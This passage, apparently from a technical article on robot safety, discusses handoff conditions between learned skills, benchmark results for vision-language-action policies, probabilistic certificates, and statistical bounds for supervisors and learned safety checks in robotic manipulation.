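Kumar and colleagues also ran the system on a real arm, a Franka FR3, which traced a C-shaped path in three dimensions while somebody pushed it. In the runs they report, the arm recovered and stopped with errors between 8.8 and 9.6 mm, within its 10 mm tolerance. In one version, the software recomputed the winning set during the motion to avoid a moving obstacle. The obstacle was virtual, so this run did not test whether a camera would detect a real one.

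The guarantee rests on five conditions:

- The grid's transitions include every motion that the arm model allows.
- The safe cells and goal cells represent the real safe region and goal correctly.
- The acceleration that the arm achieves differs from the commanded one by no more than the disturbance bound.
- The map of the workspace and its obstacles matches the room.
- The safety margin around obstacles is large enough for the gripper and its tool.

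Software can compute the grid correctly, but the conditions on acceleration, map and margin need measurements. For the robot carrying the glass, the margin would have to include the glass, and engineers would have to measure the acceleration error both with a full glass and with an empty gripper.

Recomputing during the motion adds two more conditions. First, the surroundings must not change faster than the updates arrive. On the real arm, the software requested an update every 400 milliseconds, and a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 60 cm in that time. Second, the computation must find a winning set every time. If it finds none, the arm may execute the unchecked command, so the protection can be lost when the situation becomes difficult.

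### How the grid grows

Some of the failures came from what the grid omits. The model tracks the end of the arm but not its joints, so a command that is safe in the grid can still push a joint past its limit or drive the elbow into a shelf. Kumar and colleagues plan to extend the method to the joints, but the number of cells makes this hard, since a grid with N cells along each of n dimensions has Nⁿ cells.

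| What the grid describes | Dimensions | 20 cells per dimension | 50 cells per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle position and orientation | 3 | 8,000 | 125,000 |
| Arm end in a plane, with velocity | 4 | 160,000 | 6.25 million |
| Arm end in space, with velocity | 6 | 64 million | 15.6 billion |
| Seven joints, with velocities | 14 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 6.1 × 10²³ |

The program also has to process every command in every cell. Halving the width of the cells made the cart's controller less cautious, but it multiplies the number of cells by 64 in six dimensions and by more than 16,000 in fourteen. Faster computers therefore make only a few more dimensions feasible. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) instead builds several smaller models that share some of their variables. This takes much less computation, but the variables left out of each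 model count as disturbances, which makes its controller more cautious.

For the glass robot, a grid could cover the hand's movement during the carry, where a few numbers describe the state and the physics is well understood. It could not cover the grasp in the same way, because whether a grip holds depends on friction, the shape of the glass and where the fingers touch it. The policy also chooses its movements from camera images with many thousands of pixels, and nobody can divide the space of such images into cells and compute what follows from each.

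## Why skills that work alone fail in sequence

Without a grid for the grasp, engineers have to run trials to find out what the policy does, and those trials usually start from states someone chose. On a running robot, each skill starts in the state where the previous one stopped. If the next policy cannot handle that state, the sequence fails even though both skills passed their tests.

### The handoff condition

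Let E₁ be the set of all physical states in which the first skill may end, and I₂ the initiation set of the second. The robot can be sure of continuing with the second skill if and only if

E₁ ⊆ I₂.

Every state in E₁ must also be in I₂. If the two sets only overlap, the first skill may end in a state outside I₂. In the glass plant, the row "H, start carry, CH" is correct only if the carry skill can run from every state that counts as a firm grip. An engineer must justify this assumption, along with others, before a proof about the model applies to the robot.

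Roboticists were composing controllers this way long before neural policies. Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek (1999), in *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors*, built a robot that bats a thrown ping-pong ball with a flat paddle until the ball comes to rest at a chosen spot. A thin beam divides the workspace. The paddle can pass under the beam and the ball over it, but the robot has to let go of the ball to get it across. No single controller could do the whole job, so they used several, each of which drives the ball from a surrounding region, its domain, to a small goal set, as a funnel guides sand to its spout.

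One controller "prepares" another if its goal set lies inside the other's domain. The method starts with the controller that holds the ball at its final position and works backwards, adding controllers that prepare those already in the collection. Each new controller is active only in the part of its domain that no controller nearer the goal covers, so the ball's current state alone determines which controller is active. Each controller drives the ball into the active region of one nearer the goal, so the ball reaches its final position from anywhere in the combined domains. If something knocks the ball off course, the robot continues from the ball's new state.

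Burridge and his co-authors had no formula for the domains, so they estimated them from experiments and simulation, deliberately erring on the small side. Noise still occasionally pushed the ball out of a region it should never have left. Underestimating I₂ is safe because it only makes the test stricter. For E₁, the safe error is to overestimate, which is harder to ensure for a neural policy because a sample of trials shows only some of the states in which the skill can end.

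### Why "holding the glass" can be true and too coarse

Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, extended the condition to whole plans. Let Z₀ be the set of possible starting states, and let Zₖ contain every state in which the robot may be after k skills. A plan of n skills is certain to be executable if and only if

Zₖ₋₁ ⊆ Iₖ for every k from 1 to n.

They prove that a planner can evaluate every plan if it can name each skill's initiation set and compute each Zₖ. The planner needs both abilities, because any other correct test would have to express the same conditions. On this account, a symbol is a name for a set of physical states, together with a test for membership, and the robot's skills determine which symbols it needs. One of their robots learned a symbol for an open cupboard door because it needed that symbol to predict whether it could pick up the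 bottle inside.

The computation is simplest when a skill ends in the same set of states wherever it starts. The planner can then build a graph with an arrow from one skill to another whenever the first skill's ending set lies inside the second's initiation set. Konidaris and colleagues draw no arrow if the ending set lies only partly inside the initiation set.

Suppose the carry policy was trained only on demonstrations in which the gripper holds the glass around the middle. The grasp policy sometimes takes the glass by the rim instead, so that it hangs below the fingers. The grip is firm and "holding the glass" is true in both cases, but the carry policy may tilt a hanging glass until it slips. A plant that represents both grips as the single state H permits the carry in either case.

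The designer can split the ending in two, as with the wet glasses. "Firm, middle" leads to H, and "firm, rim" leads to a new state from which a carry may end in "dropped", so the supervisor blocks that carry. The robot also needs a way to put the glass back so that it doesn't get stuck in the new state.

Konidaris and colleagues suggest splitting a skill by where it starts. For example, they would treat walking through whichever door the robot faces as a separate skill for each door, because the doors lead to different rooms. This split is more useful for a supervisor, which can prevent a skill from starting but can't control how it ends. If the glass ends up hanging from its rim only when the arm comes from above, the designer can define "start grasp from above" and "start grasp from the side" as two events, and the supervisor can block the first. If nothing the robot can detect beforehand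 predicts the grip, the designer can only split the skill by how it ends.

### The same policies, tested alone and in sequence

In *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (July 2026), Rui, Zuo and colleagues used BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated benchmark of household tasks, to measure how far learned skills fall short of the handoff condition. They trained a separate version of π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, for each of six groups of skills, such as navigation, grasping and doors.

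An agent program called the skills one after another. The policies don't reliably signal when they have finished, so a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, acted as the verifier. Every 200 simulation steps, it used pictures from the robot's head and both wrists to judge whether the skill had achieved its purpose. If it answered "yes" with confidence above 0.6, the program could move on. If a skill used up its allotted steps, the program could try again or change the plan.

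In the single-skill tests, the simulator restored the exact state in which a human demonstrator had begun that skill. The verifier scored the result, and people reviewed its decisions.

| Skill | Successes from restored states |
|---|---|
| Move to an object | 27 of 35 |
| Pick up | 28 of 29 |
| Place in a container | 11 of 13 |
| Place on a surface | 6 of 6 |
| Open a door | 7 of 7 |
| Close a door | 4 of 6 |
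| Turn on a switch | 7 of 8 |

In total, the skills succeeded in 90 of 104 trials (87%). Rui and colleagues then ran the same networks in sequence on ten tasks, with three rollouts per task. Hardly any rollouts completed their task, so they measured progress as the share of a reference plan that the robot carried out. Progress averaged 19.5% over the thirty rollouts. The tasks with the most progress were turning on a radio (50%) and making microwave popcorn (46%), and the one with the least was hiding Easter eggs (0%).

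Bad luck alone would not produce so low a figure. If every step succeeded 87% of the time and the robot never retried, it would complete an average of about 45% of each plan before its first failure. Something about running in sequence made the skills less reliable. In one round of ten rollouts, the verifier accepted only 100 of 232 attempts.

Rui and colleagues sorted 130 of the failed attempts from that round by cause. In 58, the robot reached the object but could not grasp, operate or place it. In 37, the target was out of view or the robot had chosen the wrong object. In the other 35, it stopped too far away for the next skill to begin. They regard all three kinds as failures of transfer, because the same networks did well when started from restored states.

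That conclusion is plausible, but only the 35 cases of stopping short are direct evidence of a bad handoff. A grasp that fails to close may have begun from a bad position, or it might have failed even from a clean start. Telling the two apart would require restoring a clean state between skills mid-rollout, which the simulator setup did not allow.

### A stricter check, and a check on the checker

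Rui and colleagues changed only the verifier's condition for accepting a navigation skill, keeping the tasks, starting scenes and networks the same. In the first version, the robot had to reach the target's area. In the second, the target had to appear close up, within reach of the arm. They ran one rollout per task.

| Result | Reached the area | Within arm's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
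| Navigation attempts | 74 | 99 |
| Failures: not ready for next skill | 23 | 35 |
| Failures: target not found | 31 | 37 |
| Failures: could not manipulate | 61 | 58 |
| Failed attempts in total | 115 | 130 |

The robot succeeded only at switching on the radio, and only after the stricter check had sent it back to move closer. Some failures that used to appear during the next skill now appeared at the handoff, where the program can still respond to them. But one extra success in ten single rollouts could be chance, and the robot still failed to manipulate objects almost as often as before. A better check can detect that the robot is in the wrong place, but the robot still needs a skill that can get it to the right one.

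These counts depend on the verifier, so two authors audited a sample of its decisions without knowing its verdicts. They agreed in 90% of the cases they could judge. They reached a consensus on 21 failures that the verifier had reported, and judged 20 of them to be real. The audit did not check the causes assigned to failures or estimate how often the verifier accepts a failed skill.

That error may have been common. In one rollout of the task of bringing in firewood, the verifier accepted 15 of 16 attempts, but the task failed. The person who scored the videos credited at most two of the thirteen reference steps in any of the three firewood rollouts. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which gave no credit for valid plans that differed from the reference, and the rest would be failed attempts that the verifier accepted.

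The comparison between 87% and 19.5% has other weaknesses. Several skills had fewer than ten trials. People reviewed the verifier's decisions for individual skills, one annotator scored progress from video, and the simulator's goal test determined whether a task was complete. The gap is too large for these differences to explain easily, but it is not a precise measure of how much handoffs reduce performance.

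### Skills that fail from a clean start too

A larger benchmark casts some doubt on the study's premise that the skills work well alone. In *Behavior-Skill* (August 2026), Ma, Luo and colleagues divided 10,000 demonstrations of 50 BEHAVIOR-1K tasks into 235,492 skill instances of 34 types. They too restored the simulator to the state just before a skill and let a policy try it, but they judged success by checking a logical condition on the simulator's state. The policy had twice as long as the human demonstrator had taken.

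When given an instruction for each skill, π0.5 completed 48.4% of the skills in an average demonstration, and GR00T N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia, completed 42.5%. Policies given only the instruction for the whole task did about six percentage points worse. Both models struggled with picking objects up, opening and closing lids, closing doors and pouring, but were much better at moving to an object, holding it and releasing it.

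Picking up is among the weakest skills in one study but succeeded 28 times out of 29 in the other, although both used π0.5 in the same simulated world. Ma and colleagues trained one network for all skills and tested it on all 50 tasks, whereas Rui and colleagues trained a separate network for grasping and tested it on instances from ten tasks. A visual verifier may also accept grasps that the simulator's condition rejects. Whether a skill "works alone" depends heavily on how it was trained and how success is judged.

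A skill's name is also a poor guide to its reliability. In a test on 12 tasks, π0.5 opened doors 9% of the time when making microwave popcorn and 78% of the time when cooking hot dogs. Its success rate at placing an object inside something ranged from 15% for shoes on a rack to 88% for hot dogs. A plant with one event called "start open door" would treat all these doors alike. A designer can avoid this by giving the microwave its own start event and list of endings. Every trial began from a restored state, so these figures don't measure what happens at a handoff.

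Robots can also fail long tasks because they lose track of what they have done. *HELM* (Zeng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-source VLA OpenVLA completed 91.2% of simulated tasks averaging 2.3 subgoals but only 58.4% of those averaging 5.8. In 41% of the 83 failed long episodes, the robot took an action that conflicted with a subgoal it had already completed, such as trying again to put away a mug that was already in the cabinet. Supplying the true list of completed subgoals as text raised success to 72.4%. A supervisor's current state contains the same kind of information, so a supervisor could help with these failures even if every handoff were perfect.

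### Resetting the arm between skills

A robot can make handoffs easier by returning to a standard position first. *LiLo-VLA* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, February 2026) tests this idea. A conventional motion planner moves the gripper to a fixed pose relative to the next object before a VLA takes over. After each skill, the software checks the result. If a pick fails, the arm returns to the approach pose and tries again. If a placement fails, the robot goes back to the last pick, on the assumption that it has dropped the object.

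This applies the 1999 idea of funnels to a neural policy. The planner aims at a single pose, so its ending set is small. Yang and colleagues also enlarged the policy's initiation set by starting the training demonstrations from randomly shifted and rotated poses around that target. In tests with noisy starting poses, a policy trained this way kept its success rate, while one trained only from the exact pose succeeded much less often.

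The experiments covered 21 simulated tasks, each run ten times. The short tasks chain three or four skills, either in the order of the original demonstrations or in a new order, and the long tasks chain 9 to 16.

| System | Short, original order | Short, new order | Long | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiLo-VLA | 78% | 85% | 44% | 69% |
| without visual masking | 67% | 77% | 0% | 48% |
| without recovery | 2% | 23% | 0% | 8% |
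| without the reaching step | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 83% | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

The version without the reaching step gives the fairest evidence about handoffs. It failed every time, even though it received the exact position of each object. Its policy had learned to act only near the approach pose, and the previous skill left the arm somewhere else. This shows that a policy trained this way needs the reaching step. A policy that can start from more states might need it less.

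The 41-point lead over π0.5 is harder to interpret. On short tasks in the original order, π0.5 did about as well as LiLo-VLA, probably because its training demonstrations included the same handoffs. In the new order, it often ignored the changed instruction and repeated the old sequence, which is a different kind of failure. LiLo-VLA also had exact object positions, masks that hid irrelevant objects, and retries. Without retries, its success rate fell to 8%, which means that many skills failed on the first attempt even from a good pose.

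On a real robot arm, LiLo-VLA completed 85% of its runs across eight tasks of four to eight skills each, with five trials per task. A person judged whether each skill had succeeded, so these trials are weak evidence of how the system would perform with an automatic detector.

A reset also can correct only the variables it changes. As *From Skills to Symbols* describes, most skills change some variables of the physical state and leave the others alone. Moving the arm to a standard pose does not change how the fingers hold the glass, so a glass gripped by the rim still hangs by its rim when the arm arrives. The robot has to detect such problems and correct them with another skill.

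### A readiness check for the next skill

Rui and colleagues propose a more general version of their reach check. At present the verifier tests a condition φ, that the current skill has done its job. They would also test a condition ρ that depends on which skill comes next, and continue only if both hold. After "move to", for example, ρ would require:

- before a pick-up, that the object is visible and the gripper can reach it;
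- before opening a door, that the handle or edge is visible and within reach.

Before the robot puts an object into a container, it must be holding the object, and the container's opening must be accessible. Each rule applies to the skill about to run, so a library of twenty skills needs at most twenty rules, whereas a separate rule for every ordered pair would mean four hundred. Rui and colleagues have not tested this scheme, only the arm's-reach wording for navigation.

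In the glass plant, the check would add an observable, uncontrollable report, "ready to carry" or "not ready to carry", after each firm grasp. The supervisor would permit the carry only after a "ready to carry" report. If several skills could come next, the model would have to record readiness for each, which adds states. The check is another detector, and a false "ready" would do the same damage as a false "holds" after a tug.

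Vats and colleagues tested something close to this when they trained classifiers for the skills used to open a door. They worked backwards from the last skill, as Burridge and his co-authors did when arranging their controllers. For that last skill, the pull, they sampled starting states in simulation, ran the skill from each and recorded whether the door opened. They then counted an attempt at the preceding skill as a success only if it ended in a state that the pull's classifier accepted. Each classifier therefore learned which starting states lead to a usable handoff, without hand-written rules about handles. With the recovery skills added, success in simulation rose from 71% to 92.4%, a somewhat larger gain than on the real door. The method needs a simulator realistic enough to show which handoffs will work.

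### Skills that report their own effects

The other repair changes the skill itself, as in the self-reporting Predicate-Action Skills (PACTS) that Quartey and colleagues developed. The network learns from demonstrations with labels for each moment, such as whether a barrier is open or a block is in place. From the current image, it generates a short series of motor commands and, for each future step, a number between 0 and 1 for every symbol. The software treats a number above 0.5 as "true". The robot executes the first part of the series, takes a new image and repeats the process.

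PACTS draws the movement and the forecast of its result as one sample, so the network can learn which forecast goes with which movement. This matters when the same image allows several good movements with different results. For example, a gripper might take a glass by its middle or its rim, and a separate predictor that works only from the image could forecast a middle grip while the policy reaches for the rim.

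In a two-dimensional test, a robot had to press a button to open a barrier and then push two blocks into place. The best PACTS network earned the maximum reward of 1.00 in all seven rollouts and predicted the symbols with 93.8% accuracy. A separate policy and predictor with the same architecture and training method reached a reward of 0.83 and an accuracy of 79.4%. A network with a shared image encoder but separate outputs reached a reward of 0.77 and an accuracy of 89.4%, so sharing the encoder does not account for the whole gain. PACTS predicted the symbols most accurately in all four combinations of architecture and training method.

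On two more realistic tasks, kitchen work and preparing coffee in a three-dimensional simulator, PACTS predicted symbols more accurately than the separate predictor in two of the four combinations and less accurately in the other two.

Quartey also used the forecasts to plan. In one simulated run, somebody closed the barrier while the robot was aligning a block. The updated forecasts no longer matched the plan, so the planner called the barrier-opening skill again, and the robot then finished the alignment. On a real table, a robot trained on demonstrations of packing four coloured cubes could pack just the requested cubes and leave the others. Neither result includes a success rate, so they don't show how often replanning works.

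The software uses a forecast made before the latest movement to decide whether a skill has achieved its effect, so it could report a firm grasp just before the fingers slip off. A designer could require a second forecast, based on a new image, before the software reports success to the supervisor. The forecast values are also not calibrated, so a value of 0.9 need not mean that the symbol is true nine times out of ten.

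People still have to supply the symbols and the planning model. If the only label is "holding the glass", a PACTS skill can predict that label perfectly, but the carry may still begin with the glass hanging by its rim. The designer could instead label the demonstrations with "ready to carry", so that the grasp policy would learn to predict the condition the handoff depends on. Neither Quartey nor Rui and colleagues have tested that combination.

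## Which guarantees survive imperfect skills

Readiness checks and self-reporting would make handoffs fail less often, but learned skills will still sometimes fail. Which guarantees survive depends mainly on how the designer treats each failure.

| Treatment of the failure | Example | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed in the model as an uncontrollable event | A grasp ends loose | Holds at any failure rate | Takes longer or needs help |
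| Left out, with a known limit on its probability | A firm carry drops the glass at most once in 1,000 times | Holds with a probability that the designer can calculate | Same |
| Left out, with no known limit | Condensation that nobody considered | Unknown | Unknown |

The safety proof doesn't depend on how often a listed failure occurs. If bad retraining cuts the share of grasps that end firm from 90% to 10%, the supervisor still blocks every loose carry and no glass falls, as long as the robot reports its grip correctly. But deliveries become harder to complete. If attempts are independent, the average number of grasps per delivery rises from 1.1 to 10, and a robot that calls a person after three failed grasps would do so in 73% of its tasks instead of 0.1%.

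Designers cannot list every failure in the automaton, because listing "dropped" as a possible outcome of carrying with a firm grip would force the supervisor to refuse all carries. They can instead leave the drop out and account for it separately. The supervisor's proof then covers every run in which no omitted event occurs, so the probability of a broken glass is at most the probability that some omitted event occurs. That probability is at most the sum of the probabilities of an omitted event on each occasion. If each firm carry has at most a 0.1% chance of dropping the glass, the chance of breaking a glass in a hundred carries is at most 10%. This bound holds even if drops tend to cluster.

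### From one skill to the whole task

A similar calculation gives the probability that a sequence of skills will finish. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) proposed a framework for this, and *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) extended it to robots that see only part of their surroundings. Each skill c has a set of entry states, a set of exit states and a time limit. Its specification requires the policy to reach an exit state within the time limit with probability at least p_c from every entry state. Each skill's exit set must also lie either entirely inside or entirely outside each other skill's entry set, and the handoff condition E₁ ⊆ I₂ must hold for every pair of skills that the robot may run in sequence.

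The high-level model is a small graph. Running skill c leads to the next state with probability p_c and to a permanent failure state with probability 1 − p_c. For any rule μ that chooses the next skill, the theorem states that

P(the robot reaches the goal under μ) ≥ P(the high-level model reaches the goal under μ).

For a fixed chain of n skills, the right-hand side is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. If the first k skills have succeeded, the robot is in an entry state of the next skill. From any such state, that skill succeeds with probability at least pₖ₊₁, whatever happened earlier, so each additional skill multiplies the bound by its own p.

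The argument doesn't assume that failures are independent, because the bound holds from every entry state. An average over entry states would not be enough. Suppose the carry always succeeds with a glass held around the middle and always fails with one held by the rim. If 95% of its test trials used a middle grip, its average success rate is 95%, but if the grasp policy always takes glasses by the rim, the two skills together always fail. The only valid p for this carry is 0, unless the designer removes rim grips from its entry set, in which case a grasp that ends at the rim has to count as a failed grasp.

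The theorem also works in reverse, to set training targets. Given a required probability for the whole task, a program searches for the p_c values with the smallest sum that would achieve it. For a single chain of ten skills and a target of 90%, each skill needs about 98.95%. If one skill stops improving at 97%, the other nine need about 99.2%. In experiments with a labyrinth that had lava in some rooms, the system avoided rooms whose policies had not learned well enough and never trained the policies it did not need. In the 2023 experiments, Neary and colleagues reused trained policies in a new environment. Before the agent had taken a step there, the model correctly predicted that the combined policies would meet their target.

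This model is too coarse for the glass robot because it sends every failure to the same state. A missed grasp therefore counts the same as a broken glass, and a successful second attempt doesn't count as a success. A designer would want separate bounds for harmless and harmful failures.

The larger difficulty is finding a valid p_c, which can be no higher than the success probability from the worst entry state. Nobody can observe that probability directly. Neary and colleagues estimate it by running the policy from different entry states, so in practice the theorem, though exact, is applied to estimated inputs.

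### What 29 trials can support

The grasps that succeeded in 28 of 29 trials from restored states show how weak such estimates can be. The table compares three figures an engineer might use for each skill in a chain of ten, assuming every skill had the same test result.

| Figure used for each skill | One skill | Ten in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Observed success rate | 96.55% | 70% |
| Lower end of a two-sided 95% confidence interval | 82% | 14% |
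| Lower end, adjusted for ten different skills | 75% | 6% |

The second row allows for luck in a small sample. A skill with a true success rate below 82% would succeed in at least 28 of 29 trials less than 2.5% of the time. The third row is needed if the chain contains ten different skills, each with its own 29 trials. Each interval has a 2.5% chance of being too optimistic, so the chance that at least one is too optimistic can be as high as 25%. The intervals must be wider to bring that chance back to 2.5%.

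Better evidence takes many more trials. To support a 90% bound for a chain of ten uses of the same skill, the skill would have to succeed about 350 times in a row. A 99% bound would take about 3,700 successes in a row. If the ten skills were all different, each would need even more.

Even the 14% assumes that the trials began in the kind of state from which the robot will actually start the skill. The confidence interval accounts for random sampling error, but not for testing from the wrong starting states. In a sequence, the previous skill may leave the gripper shifted, the object displaced or the camera at an odd angle. If it always leaves such a state and the next skill always fails from there, the chain's success rate is zero, and 10,000 more trials from restored states would not reveal it. Similarly, Rui and colleagues expect that training on more demonstrations from clean states would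 add data where the skills are already competent, not where they fail.

Engineers can instead start each skill's trials where the previous skill ended. The probability that a fixed sequence succeeds is exactly the product of each skill's success rate among the runs in which all the earlier skills succeeded. These rates are averages over real handoffs, so engineers don't have to find the worst starting state. However, the rates apply only to that sequence and those networks. If engineers retrain the grasp skill, they have to test the carry skill again, even though its policy has not changed.

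*Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) builds a planner on averages of this kind. An agent crosses a grid of rooms while avoiding moving obstacles. A neural policy learns to leave each room through a given exit, and the training also produces a small model of the room with a limit on the model's average error. This limit is "probably approximately correct", meaning it holds with high confidence but not with certainty. The planner then chooses an exit for each room.

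A policy's performance depends on where the agent enters the room, which depends on a planner that has not been built yet. Delgrange and colleagues therefore estimate the entrances using a planner that chooses at random. A standard learning algorithm never found a way to the distant target, but the combined controller reached it with high probability, and its measured success rate was close to the prediction.

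### Certificates that cover every starting state

If engineers have equations for the motion, they can prove a bound for all starting states at once. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, train each policy together with a certificate, a second neural network V that assigns a number to every physical state. A verifier checks that:

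- V is at most 1 in every starting state;
- V is at least λ in every unsafe state, where λ is greater than 1;
- V is never negative, and stays above some positive number outside the target;
- outside the target, wherever V is at most λ, its expected value after the next step is at most γV, where γ is less than 1.

V shrinks on average, so the probability that it ever climbs from 1 to λ is at most 1/λ. It also cannot shrink forever outside the target, because it has a positive minimum there. The system therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ. Žikelić and colleagues improve this to

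1 − γᴺ/λ,

where N is a lower limit on the number of steps that the system would need to reach an unsafe state. In one of their examples, with λ = 100 and γ = 0.99, this cuts the bound on the failure probability from 1% to about 0.13%.

The target region of one policy serves as the starting region of the next, so the handoff condition holds by construction and the bounds multiply. Žikelić and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent that crosses nine rooms while random noise disturbs its movement. A single policy for the whole route sometimes hit a wall, and the verifier could not certify it. After splitting the task, they certified a route of three policies with bounds of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which give 33.0% for the whole task. None of the runs they plotted for this route hit a wall, so the true success rate is probably much higher than the certified one.

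A certified 33% is of little use for a delivery robot. Even that figure required a formula for the motion and the exact distribution of the noise, for an agent whose state was two coordinates. Nobody has comparable equations for the grasp.

Later work tries to make the certificates tighter or easier to obtain. According to *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026), certificates that do not change over time need large neural networks, but verifiers can handle only simple networks. It derives time-varying certificates that give tighter bounds. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) describes how deep policies often fall short of a high certified probability, after which engineers retrain and try again without knowing what to improve. *VeRecycle* (2025) addresses how to recover guarantees from an existing certificate after the system changes.

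### Supervisors that use probabilities

Ramadge and Wonham's algorithm does not use probabilities, but other methods use them to compute the supervisor itself. *Bounded Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning of Supervisors for Stochastic Discrete Event Systems* (Oura, Ushio and Sakakibara, 2021) uses a plant that gives the probability of each next event for each set of permitted events. The supervisor still only permits or refuses events, but it does so to maximize the probability of meeting the requirement.

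The requirement can include words such as "always" and "eventually". To make "eventually" easier to compute with, Oura and colleagues translate the requirement into an automaton with counters and a limit K. For the glass, K would roughly limit the number of steps before delivery. Their algorithm finds the states from which the supervisor is certain to meet the requirement, and elsewhere it maximizes the probability of reaching them. They prove that the supervisor achieves the highest possible probability and, within the region of certain success, lets the plant reach as many states as possible. Merging several optimal control policies into one supervisor does not ensure this, because permitting more events changes the probabilities of what happens next.

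Suppose a firm carry drops the glass once in a thousand times, and the plant lists this outcome. The classical algorithm then finds no safe nonblocking supervisor. With a large step limit K, the probabilistic method permits firm carries, normally returns loosely gripped glasses to the table, and delivers the glass with a probability of almost 99.9%. But close to the limit it might permit a loose carry, because running out of steps and breaking the glass both count as failing the requirement. A designer who considers a broken glass worse has to specify that separately.

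Oura and colleagues also present a version that learns by trial and error when the probabilities are unknown. They demonstrated it in simulation, but a real robot would have to break glasses to learn how often a loose carry fails.

### When the planner keeps trying

The overall error rate also rises when a planner can repeat its requests. Suppose a robot has to carry a glass past a bystander, and a learned check examines each route the planner proposes. The check wrongly permits any given unsafe route 5% of the time. If the planner keeps proposing unsafe routes until one passes, and the errors are independent, the probability that one passes within k proposals is 1 − 0.95ᵏ.

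| Unsafe routes proposed | Probability that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |

Wan and colleagues use these numbers to show that the robot's error rate can differ from the error rate per proposal. Many planners normally retry after a refusal, so the planner doesn't have to be malicious for this to happen. If the errors are not independent, the probability of at least one error in ten proposals can be anywhere from 5%, when all the checks fail together, to 50%, when no two fail together.

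Their Theorem 1 shows that a designer instead has to control the probability that the set of permitted actions contains at least one unsafe action. The check produces this complete set before the planner chooses. For the worst possible planner, the probability of executing an unsafe proposal equals the probability that the set contains an unsafe action. It cannot be higher because the robot executes only proposals from the set, and it reaches this limit if the planner knows the true state and picks an unsafe action whenever the set contains one.

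If the set fails with probability 5%, the risk for that decision stays at 5% however many proposals the planner makes. But a set is harder to certify than a single action. One way to certify ten routes is to test each at an error rate of 0.5%, though this stricter test also refuses more safe routes.

A supervisor in Ramadge and Wonham's sense already works with sets, because it computes S(s) before the planner proposes anything. Wan and colleagues recommend a statistical version of the rule such a supervisor follows when it can't observe some events. In their version, the software keeps a set Cₜ of physical states that very probably contains the true state, and permits only actions that are safe from every state in Cₜ.

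Over a run of T decisions, the theorem gives

P(safety violation) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η.

αₜ is an upper bound on the probability that the permitted set at decision t contains an unsafe action, whatever happened before. The last term, η, is the remaining risk in the engineers' design-time safety argument, including the argument for the fallback controller. If αₜ is 0.1% at every decision, the bound for a run of 100 decisions is 10% plus η.

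We can avoid adding up the risk at every step if a deterministic program computes the permitted actions from Cₜ and the true state stays inside Cₜ for the entire run with probability at least 1 − Γ. The bound is then Γ + η. This probability has to apply to the whole state, not to each measured quantity separately. If 13 independent quantities each have a 95% chance of lying inside their intervals, the chance that all 13 do is only 51%.

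The theorem also requires that the planner have no other way to command the motors and no way to weaken the check. A rule that skips the check when a planner reports high confidence would break the second condition, because a planner could always report high confidence. If both conditions hold, engineers can replace the planner, even during a run, without repeating the safety argument. A worse planner leads to more refusals and more use of the fallback, but the bound stays the same. Poor sensing also leads to more refusals, since it leaves more states in Cₜ.

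### How much deviation a supervisor withstands

None of these bounds covers a failure that nobody has listed or measured. Engineers can still ask how wrong the plant model can be before the supervised system becomes unsafe. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) defines a deviation as a set of extra transitions added to the plant. The supervisor tolerates a deviation if the supervised system remains safe with those transitions included. The analysis lists every maximal tolerated deviation, meaning one to which no transition can be added without losing safety. Only additions matter for safety, because removing transitions cannot make a safe system unsafe. Removing them can, however, eliminate the only route to a finished task, so the analysis does not show whether the system stays nonblocking.

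Take the supervisor that refuses loose carries, and suppose it also refuses any skill start that its model does not contain. Adding some transitions to the glass plant has the following effects:

- "G, firm, L" means that the robot reports a loose grip as firm. The supervisor permits the carry and the glass may fall, so it does not tolerate this deviation.
- "G, loose, H" means that the robot reports a firm grip as loose. The supervisor permits only "put back", which the plant does not allow from H. The robot is stuck, but the glass is safe.
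- "B, returned, L" means that the robot reports putting the glass back while still holding it. The supervisor permits only a new grasp, which the plant does not allow from L, so the robot is again stuck and safe.
- "L, start grasp, X" means that starting a grasp with a glass in the hand drops it. This is harmless alone, because the supervisor refuses a grasp whenever it knows that the robot holds a glass.

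The last two are safe separately but not together. After the false "returned", the supervisor permits a grasp, the fingers open and the glass falls. The analysis therefore has to consider sets of transitions, and there can be several maximal safe sets. The glass plant has 9 states and 9 events, so there are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 possible transitions, of which 718 are missing from the plant. Any set of these missing transitions is a possible deviation, so there are 2⁷¹⁸ of them. Meira-Góes and colleagues avoid checking every set by turning the problem into controller synthesis.

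The method was applied to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose design flaw caused overdoses, several of them fatal. The safety rule is that a component called the flattener must be in place whenever the machine fires an X-ray beam. The environment is a nurse who selects X-ray or electron mode, presses "enter", waits until the beam is ready and fires it. If the nurse follows this sequence exactly, the modelled machine is safe, so ordinary verification finds nothing wrong. The tolerance analysis shows that the machine also stays safe if the nurse presses "enter" repeatedly, but that it tolerates strictly fewer deviations than its predecessor, the Therac-20. Comparing the two exposed the software bug, and with the bug fixed both models tolerate the same deviations.

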